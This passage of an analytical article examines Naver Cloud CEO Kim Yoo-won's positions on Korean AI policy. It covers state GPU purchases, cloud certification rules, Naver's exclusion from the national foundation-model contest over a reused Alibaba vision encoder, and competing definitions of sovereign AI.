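In return, Naver Cloud will house the state's GPUs in its data centre and operate them until 2031. It values its own right of use at 245.7 billion won, or about 97 million won over roughly five years for each of the 2,544 GPUs it will run for others. Whether this is a good deal for the state depends on what the space, electricity, cooling and staff cost Naver Cloud. Kim's remarks about data centres suggest that at least the space is valuable, because racks filled with public GPUs cannot hold Naver's own.

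GPUs from the first round are already in use. DigitalToday reported that NHN Cloud began supplying companies and researchers on 1 April 2026 and linked about 4,000 of its GPUs into a single system. According to The Asia Business Daily's *NHN Cloud*, the four teams then left in the Independent AI Foundation Model project, the state's contest for domestic models, were due to start work on GPUs there in August. Naver Cloud had been eliminated from the contest in January but still won the largest known allocation of the second round in June.

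### Data from factories and a model for security

Kim has said less about data. At the November press conference he argued that makers of semiconductors, ships and cars cannot simply buy AI as a finished product. He said they and the AI company need to do research together, collect data and share feedback on the results. He was asking this of manufacturers, and there is no record of him asking the ministry for public data. The 30 billion won for training data in the April 2025 plan was for the teams in the model contest.

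Kim is probably right that factories need this. A general language model has been trained on plenty of text about welding, but not on the sensor readings from a particular shipyard or the records of which welds later cracked. Such records are also trade secrets. A yard that shares them with Naver Cloud will want to know whether the company can sell the improved model to a rival. Kim does not address this in his reported remarks, but a state subsidy for shared data would have to address it.

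Kim argued more directly for public support in September 2026. The ministry had just chosen a consortium of 32 companies and institutions led by Naver Cloud to build a cybersecurity model, over a rival group led by SK Telecom. It will lend the consortium up to 256 Nvidia B200 GPUs for ten months, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). In his keynote two weeks later, Kim called the model infrastructure for national competitiveness. He said that attackers had begun to use AI and that defenders had to keep developing their abilities. 방 reported that he wanted a model that understands how particular industries work. Kim added that Naver Cloud spends more than 40 billion won a year on security and will spend more.

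Security is a good candidate for public money because companies are likely to spend too little on it themselves. A company that stops an intrusion also protects its customers and suppliers, who pay nothing for it. The GPU loan is also small, covering about a sixth of the number Naver Cloud may use for itself under the 2026 purchase and lasting a much shorter time. But calling the model infrastructure implies that other people can use it. The description fits if hospitals and small manufacturers get it cheaply, but if Naver Cloud mainly sells it to large customers, the state will have helped to pay for a commercial product.

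### What Naver and its competitors asked for

Naver made its clearest request for money without Kim. On 19 February 2025, the day before the government adopted its computing plan, ten members of the National Assembly's science and technology committee visited Naver's headquarters. Kim Hyun, a Democratic Party lawmaker on the committee, said afterwards that Naver had asked for wider financial support, including for GPUs, and for help training and attracting specialists. The Asia Business Daily's *To Catch Up with AI, GPU and Talent Acquisition Are Essential* names Choi Soo-yeon, Ha Jung-woo and the head of Naver's robotics laboratory as the company's representatives. The lawmakers also discussed military service exemptions for AI specialists, which are available to small and medium-sized firms but not to large ones.

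Kim did attend the meeting that the new science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, held at Naver's Sejong data centre on 24 July 2025. Financial News' *Baekyeonghun Minister, "AI Data Center Must Secure Price Competitiveness* (2025) lists him among those present but does not quote him. The detailed requests in The Asia Business Daily's *Parking Lot Regulations for Data Centers?* came from other people:

- Lee Jun-hee of Samsung SDS complained that builders must provide large car parks for data centres with almost no staff, and sculptures as well.
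- Kim Dong-hoon of NHN Cloud wanted the state to secure land and power and lease them to companies for long periods, which he said would lower prices for public services.
- Park Sung-yul of LG Uplus asked the government to use the sites and permits that companies already had.
- The heads of NIPA and the Korea Data Center Council wanted a special law for data centres.

Most of this would cost the state much less than GPUs. Bae called the complaint about car parks valid and promised simpler permits. He also defended the GPU programme with an argument close to Kim's, that Korean clouds could compete with foreign ones only if they could match their prices.

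The special law should take effect in early 2027, according to Shin & Kim. Naver Cloud is involved in the next steps because it leads one of three working groups in the AI Data Center Alliance, which the ministry launched in July 2026. The group covers companies that build and run data centres. In October, Ryu again raised the issue of power, saying that electricity was hard to obtain and could hold back the whole industry. He asked the state to help with supply and permits so that Korean companies could compete fairly with foreign ones. These requests reflect Naver Cloud's positions and fit well with Kim's remarks about buildings and electricity, but Kim did not make them himself.

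### Lasting capacity or help for large companies

The GPUs that the state bought in 2026 will be several generations old by 2031. The buildings, the grid connections and the skills needed to run thousands of GPUs together will stay useful for longer. In the purchase programme, the cloud companies own the buildings and connections and employ the engineers with those skills. Under the April plan, the government looked for companies with experience of large systems and room in their data centres, which favoured those that were already big.

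Speed was a good reason for that choice. NHN Cloud had public GPUs running less than a year after its selection, while the national centre, which the government planned first, will not open until 2028. The state has also divided the two rounds among five companies, and only Naver Cloud took part in both.

The GPUs that Naver Cloud keeps for itself are harder to defend. In July 2026 Naver, Nvidia and the investment company Brookfield announced plans to expand AI computing at Sejong from 55 to 200 megawatts by 2028, five times the first stage of the national centre (NVIDIA, 2026). A company with such partners can get GPUs without the state. The 1,576 chips it keeps therefore make sense only as payment for running the other 2,544. Unlike cash, this payment lets Naver Cloud develop its own models on the chips, while a start-up with a competing model has to apply for time on the public share.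 The state would do better to ask for bids in cash, or at least to publish what it would have paid.

Bae Seong-jun, an executive at Naver Cloud, made a different proposal at a forum on 6 October 2026. He said the state should stop buying equipment for each agency and subscribe to cloud services instead, under contracts lasting several years with charges based on use. iNews24 also reported that he wants more public business because he sees government as almost the only stable source of demand for Korean clouds. Private customers often prefer foreign ones, which had 62.1 per cent of the Korean market for rented computing infrastructure in 2021. The proposal suits his employer, but it would also have an advantage for taxpayers, because the cloud company would own the chips and bear the loss when they became outdated. A long contract with a high minimum payment would shift much of that risk back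 to the state.

### Who will use it all

Nobody bid for the national centre in 2025, evidently because companies doubted that it could earn enough. At the ceremony in August 2026, Bae Kyung-hoon said the mood had completely reversed and that foreign companies were now eager to invest in Korea. Naver's plans support his claim, but the terms had also changed, and even then only one group came forward. The ministry also intends to help the centre find customers and money in its early period, according to 서 (2026), *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*. This suggests that the ministry is not relying on the market alone.

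Naver has faced the same question about its plans for a gigawatt of AI computing. Its finance chief, Kim Hee-cheol, said the company could fill part of the capacity with its own work, according to 박 (2026), in *김희철 네이버 CFO "AI 팩토리 수급 안정성 문제 없어"*. This is a sensible fallback for Naver, which runs search, shopping and other services, but the national centre has no such business. If start-ups and universities do not use it, the centre will have to depend on its shareholders or government projects, and a centre that mostly served Samsung and Naver would be hard to justify as a public investment.

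At the same press conference where he said 60,000 GPUs were too few, Kim was asked about an AI bubble. He said he had been wary of one for some time and that the value AI produces has to exceed what it costs. He thought this would take lighter models, which need less computing for each task. That is consistent with wanting more GPUs. His test is useful for public spending too, and by that test the chips in Haenam count as a cost. A queue for free or discounted GPUs would not show that they are worth the money, since people will use cheap computing for projects they would never pay for in full. Better evidence would be a start-up that develops a product on the state's GPUs and keeps renting them at the normal price after its discount ends.

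## What counts as domestic AI

Kim has spoken most bluntly about whose technology deserves to be called sovereign. On 23 April 2025, at a press event in southern Seoul, Naver Cloud announced three small HyperCLOVA X models that other companies, except competitors above a certain size, could download and use commercially. Kim said the release was meant to strengthen Korea's sovereign AI ecosystem. He called sovereign AI more than a marketing term, describing it as an inevitable trend amid growing rivalry between the United States and China. He also cited the war in Ukraine as evidence that a country's ability to run its own AI is a matter of national security (*Naver claims its open source HyperClova AI models can rival ChatGPT 4o*, Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025).

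Kim thought few countries could manage it. Asia Economy's *Yoo Won Kim, Naver Cloud CEO* reports him saying that South Korea was "almost the only one" apart from the two great powers. *AI sovereignty imperative for national security, Naver Cloud CEO says* (Yoo, 2025) reports the claim without the "almost". Both versions leave out France, although Ha Jung-woo had held up the French start-up Mistral as an example to the National Assembly a year earlier.

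### KT and Microsoft

Kim was sharpest about KT, the telecommunications company, which had recently announced that it would develop sovereign AI with Microsoft. He called it absurd to simply import foreign technology and rebrand it as sovereign. He added that a nation whose fate depends on an order from the US president is not sovereign.

His complaint combines a test of origin (who made the technology) with a test of control (whether somebody abroad could take it away). The two tests often give the same result, but not when a Korean company downloads a foreign model that it can keep for good, or builds its own model and runs it on an American cloud.

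KT is not known to have replied. The closest argument to its case comes from a Microsoft executive named Yeh, who said that many countries had spent four years trying to develop their own language models and that only France's Mistral had gained any recognition, Digital Today reported. Yeh thought Korea should invest in its real strengths, making chips and using AI in companies. This argument is serious because a hospital or ministry that wants a good assistant now gains little from waiting for a Korean one, and a Korean partner could adapt a foreign model to local needs and keep the data in the country.

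Kim's point about control still holds, because a contract between KT and Microsoft cannot bind the American government. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, in June 2026 showed that the risk was real. An Anthropic customer sued the US government over the suspension. *페이블5가 촉발한 외산 AI 리스크…네이버클라우드, 정부 전용 리전으로 AI 주권 확보* (남, 2026) reports that Kang Min-seok, a director at Naver Cloud, said defence and public services should rely on foreign models as little as possible. Kang was also presenting his company's alternative, government-only server rooms in Sejong with their own power supply and no physical connection to the internet.

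### Who may host the government's data

At the same event in April 2025, Kim defended the rules that keep American cloud companies out of most public-sector work. A cloud supplier to Korean public bodies needs a certificate under the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP), which has low, medium and high grades. The low grade covers only public information, such as a government website or advice for tourists. According to Asia Economy, the main difference between low and medium is physical network separation, which requires the supplier to run public-sector work on equipment it does not share with private customers. Under the alternative, logical separation, software keeps customers apart on shared equipment.

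Amazon, Google and Microsoft run largely standardised systems around the world, so separate machines for Korean agencies cost them extra. Critics of the Korean rule also point out that physical separation is becoming less common and that the US Department of Defense allows logical separation to a significant extent. In its 2025 report on trade barriers, the US Trade Representative called on Korea to ease the certification rules. Yeh complained that only Korean companies could be certified, presumably referring to the grades above the lowest.

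Kim answered that foreign companies should meet Korea's standards, and that asking Korea to lower them was "crossing the line". He called the rules necessary safeguards for critical infrastructure and denied that they were protectionist, saying that the private market is fully open and many Korean companies already use foreign clouds. Lee reports in *Park Won-gi, CEO of Naver Cloud, "CSAP Reorganization Differs from Global Trends"* that in January 2023 Park, Kim's predecessor at Naver Cloud, criticised the government's introduction of the three certification grades as out of step with global trends.

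The security argument has some force. If attackers find a flaw in the software that separates customers, physical separation can stop them from moving from a shopping site to a tax office. But the rule does little to address Kim's own worry about foreign control. An American company could install separate machines in Korea, earn the medium grade and still have to obey orders from the US government. A Korean company that relied on logical separation would not earn that grade, even though it would not be subject to such orders. To address Kim's worry, the state should ask who can shut the service down and from where.

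Kim is right about the private market, where foreign suppliers already have most of the business, and this helps explain why government contracts matter so much to Naver Cloud. The company would lose from open competition for those contracts, so the strict rule Kim defends is also good for its sales. The rule may still be right, but that commercial interest is a reason to want evidence of its benefits from somebody other than Korean cloud companies.

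### How the cloud rules are changing

The government has since moved towards the American position. In April 2026 it announced that the National Intelligence Service would take over certifying public clouds. Until then the science ministry and the intelligence service had each done their own review, and the Electronic Times expected the change to save suppliers time and money.

In September the intelligence service circulated a draft of new cloud security guidelines that would make it much easier for foreign companies to enter the public sector. 최 (2026), in *[단독]국정원, 클라우드 보안 개정…해외 CSP 공공 진입 문턱 낮춘다* attributes the change to trade friction with the United States and other countries, as well as rising demand for cloud computing as agencies adopt AI. The service hoped to publish a final version as early as that month, but it is unclear whether it did. Edaily's *GPU까지 물리분리?* (2026) links the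 revision to a new security framework for government networks, which the service wants in full use in 2027. ZDNet Korea reported that from the second half of that year, public bodies will also be able to buy security products with recognised international certificates. At present, encryption products need the intelligence service's own approval.

The most important change in the draft would let suppliers keep the control plane, the part of a cloud that operators use to start, stop and manage everything else, abroad. Allowing this is riskier than relaxing physical separation, because a company or government with access to the control plane may be able to interrupt a Korean agency's services even if all the agency's data is stored in Seoul.

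Korean cloud companies have responded more mildly than Kim did in 2025. They told ZDNet Korea that they do not oppose foreign competition itself, but that loosening the rules would be unfair to companies that had invested in meeting the old standard. This is a reasonable complaint about the transition, though it is not evidence that the old standard made anyone safer. The state could address much of the complaint by letting Korean companies use the looser rules at the same time.

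### The contest for a Korean model

Naver Cloud faced a different kind of strict rule in the Independent AI Foundation Model project. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies can adapt for many tasks. The government launched the project in June 2025 to produce Korean models that perform at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading ones. In August it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, part of the NCSoft games group. The teams would receive computing power and data, and regular evaluations would eliminate some of them.

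The first evaluation gave 40 points for standard tests, 35 for the judgement of ten outside experts and 25 for the views of 49 users. A team also had to show that its model was independent. Digital Today describes three parts to this requirement:

- On the technical side, the team had to design the model and train it from the beginning. It could use open-source designs, but it had to initialise the weights first. Weights are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and initialising them means discarding what anyone else's training has put there.
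- As a matter of policy, Korea had to be able to develop and run the model in any situation, free from outside control.
- The ethical part covered licences and credit for other people's work.

On 15 January 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that LG AI Research had come first with 90.2 points. The ministry had planned to eliminate one team but removed two: NC AI, which had scored too low, and Naver Cloud, which had scored well enough to continue but had failed the independence requirement.

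The ministry objected to Naver Cloud's encoders, the components that turn pictures and sound into numbers a language model can use. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said the company had taken weights from an existing open model and used them without updating them, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Bizhankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated* reported that he compared this to free-riding on someone else's training experience.

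### The foreign parts of HyperCLOVA X

Naver Cloud put forward HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, according to Digital Today. The model's vision encoder came from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Two technical papers by the company's HyperCLOVA X Team, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), show a wider mixture of Korean and foreign parts. Omni is a smaller model that also handles sound.

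| Part | Origin | What Naver Cloud did |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (32B Think) | Naver Cloud | Trained it, beginning with 6 trillion tokens (pieces of words) |
| Tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (32B Think) | OpenAI | Replaced the rules for Korean |
| Filter for Korean training text (32B Think) | Alibaba | Trained it further to recognise poor documents |
| Vision encoder (both models) | Alibaba | Trained it further on Korean material |
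| Audio encoder (Omni) | An outside model that started from OpenAI's Whisper | Kept it frozen |

These papers conflict with part of the ministry's explanation. Ryu said the video and audio encoders were frozen, but both papers describe the vision encoder as "unfrozen throughout training". Only the audio encoder stayed frozen, and the paper on 32B Think does not describe an audio encoder. The ministry may have conflated the two models or relied on other documents.

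A comparison by outside developers supports the company on this detail. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that they found a cosine similarity of 99.51 per cent between the vision encoder's weights and Alibaba's. Cosine similarity is a measure of how closely two sets of weights, treated as arrows, point in the same direction. An unmodified copy should score 100 per cent, and two encoders trained separately from random weights would normally score close to zero. Naver Cloud most likely started with Alibaba's weights and changed them a little.

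But that was still enough to fail, because the rule required a team to initialise the weights before training, and training Alibaba's weights further does not satisfy it. Days earlier, Upstage had faced a similar accusation, that its model derived from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. On 2 January, Upstage let the public inspect its training logs and the model's saved versions. It showed that the model had started from random weights, and its accuser apologised.

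### Naver's defence and Kim's own standard

Naver compared the encoder to an optic nerve and said it had built the brain, which handles language and reasoning, entirely itself. It called the choice a sensible use of proven open technology and noted that it had its own encoder, VUClip. It also told the ministry that the encoder was only a small part of the model. Asia Economy's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that Ryu said this explanation came too late to count and that Naver had not asked about encoders beforehand.

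After the decision, Naver Cloud said it respected the ministry's judgement and would not apply for the place that had opened up, Asia Economy reported in *Naver Cloud Accepts Defeat in National AI Project*. Choi Soo-yeon, the chief executive of the parent company, accepted the result on an earnings call but denied that it reflected Naver's technological competitiveness, The Investor reported. Kim himself is not known to have commented.

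The ministry had a good reason for its rule, because it was paying for Korean teams to learn how to train large models, and a team learns less about training an encoder if it starts with a finished one. Naver Cloud's defence makes its choice harder to understand, since a company with its own encoder could have used that. Still, the ministry should have spelled out how the rule applied to components. Lee found that the guidelines left room for interpretation on encoders, and critics in Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) complain that the criteria changed between the selection of teams and the evaluation. The ministry promised more detailed standards for the next stage, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team had done.

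Kim's standard from April 2025 does not rule out the model as a whole, because he objected to companies that "simply" import technology and relabel it, and Naver Cloud had trained a large language model of its own. But the vision encoder fails on origin, because it was foreign technology inside a product that the company had entered as Korean. If KT had done the same with a Microsoft component, Kim would very likely have objected.

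The model does much better on control. Naver Cloud has its own copy of the encoder, so Alibaba cannot switch it off from China. One expert quoted by Lee warned that Alibaba could withdraw the licence, but Ryu said the company had used open source without licensing problems. If Alibaba changed the licence for future versions, Naver Cloud would be left with an ageing component that it could replace. That is much less serious than suddenly losing access to a hosted American model.

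### The contest after Naver Cloud

The ministry gave the vacant place to the start-up Motif Technologies, then eliminated Motif on 18 August 2026, leaving Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Selects Upstage, SK Telecom, and LG AI* (2026). By the end of September the government was reconsidering the final evaluation and discussing a separate effort to build a model at the global frontier. Nam reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026) that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said Korea should pursue both, and that his ministry denied having decided to end the contest.

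Outside the contest, most developers do not have to meet a test of origin. Moon's *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (2026) reports that nearly half of the models Korean developers released in 2026 are based on Chinese technology, overwhelmingly Alibaba's. Naver Cloud's use of one Alibaba component looks modest by comparison. Despite the exclusion, the ministry chose Naver Cloud's consortium in September for the security project, which The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) describes as an effort to build a sovereign model.

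### From making AI to controlling it

Kim had already widened his use of the term "sovereign AI" before the exclusion, when he introduced "Sovereign 2.0" in November 2025. BizHankook quotes him as saying that the earlier idea centred on technological self-reliance in language and culture, while the new one extended to industry and daily life and aimed at national competitiveness. This changed the purpose of sovereign AI, but he did not say how much of it had to be Korean.

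His company's work with foreign suppliers has grown since then. In a March 2025 speech, Kim had presented Naver's in-house chain of models, data centres and cloud services as essential to sovereign AI, while also describing a computing platform built with Nvidia. In June 2026 he said at an Nvidia event in Taiwan that Naver Cloud was a perfect fit for Nvidia's strategy. The Electronic Times reported that Naver Cloud will also use technology from Nvidia's open language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, to improve HyperCLOVA X. It isn't yet clear whether Naver Cloud will borrow the model's methods or take its weights, a difference that would matter a great deal under the contest's rule.

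On 6 October 2026 Bae Seong-jun, the Naver Cloud executive who proposed cloud subscriptions for government, offered a definition of sovereign AI that suits this way of working. He defined it as the ability to build, run and change the whole system according to decisions made in Korea, iNews24 reported. He said sovereignty in computing is essentially the power to decide, not ownership. Under this definition, a country can use foreign chips and models if it decides where the data goes, which security rules apply and who may change the service or its price. He argued that practically no country can supply every layer itself, and that experience in running a cloud is harder to acquire quickly than chips or models.

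Bae's definition fits what Kim said about the US president, since both are about control, but it is harder to reconcile with Kim's contempt for imported technology. KT could adopt Bae's wording and say that its work with Microsoft is sovereign as long as KT makes the decisions. The test of that claim would be whether KT could keep the service running and change it if Microsoft withdrew. That is a better question than where the technology came from, and Naver Cloud should have to answer it about its own suppliers too. Kim has not publicly endorsed Bae's definition or withdrawn his own remarks.

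The definition also suits Naver Cloud. It allows foreign models, nine months after the company lost a contest over foreign weights, and makes the cloud, the company's main business, the layer that Korea must keep. Bae supported his call for more public business by noting that only 42.4 per cent of public information systems had moved to the cloud, against a target of 100 per cent by 2030, while the interior ministry's budget for the move had fallen from 178.6 billion won in 2022 to 65.2 billion in 2026. Kim had defended the barriers to the public market on security grounds. Bae's case for public demand is closer to industrial policy, and he is more candid about what Korean cloud companies stand to gain.

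Kim spoke only briefly at Naver Cloud's defence AI seminar on 18 September 2026. He said that the company's AI and software would help strengthen the country's defence, and he hoped that what it built would spread from Korea to the rest of the world. Yu Kyung-bum, who runs the company's defence business, said that sovereignty is a condition of survival in defence, according to iNews24. Yu proposed partly training a model on public and unclassified data, then moving it inside the military's closed network to finish training it on secret data. The armed forces would keep control of the data and the model.

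In principle, they could do the same with a foreign open model. But origin matters most in defence, because nobody can reliably inspect another developer's weights for hidden behaviour, even if they own a copy. Kim did not discuss this in his reported remarks, although it would be a stronger argument for Korean-made models than the one he used against KT.
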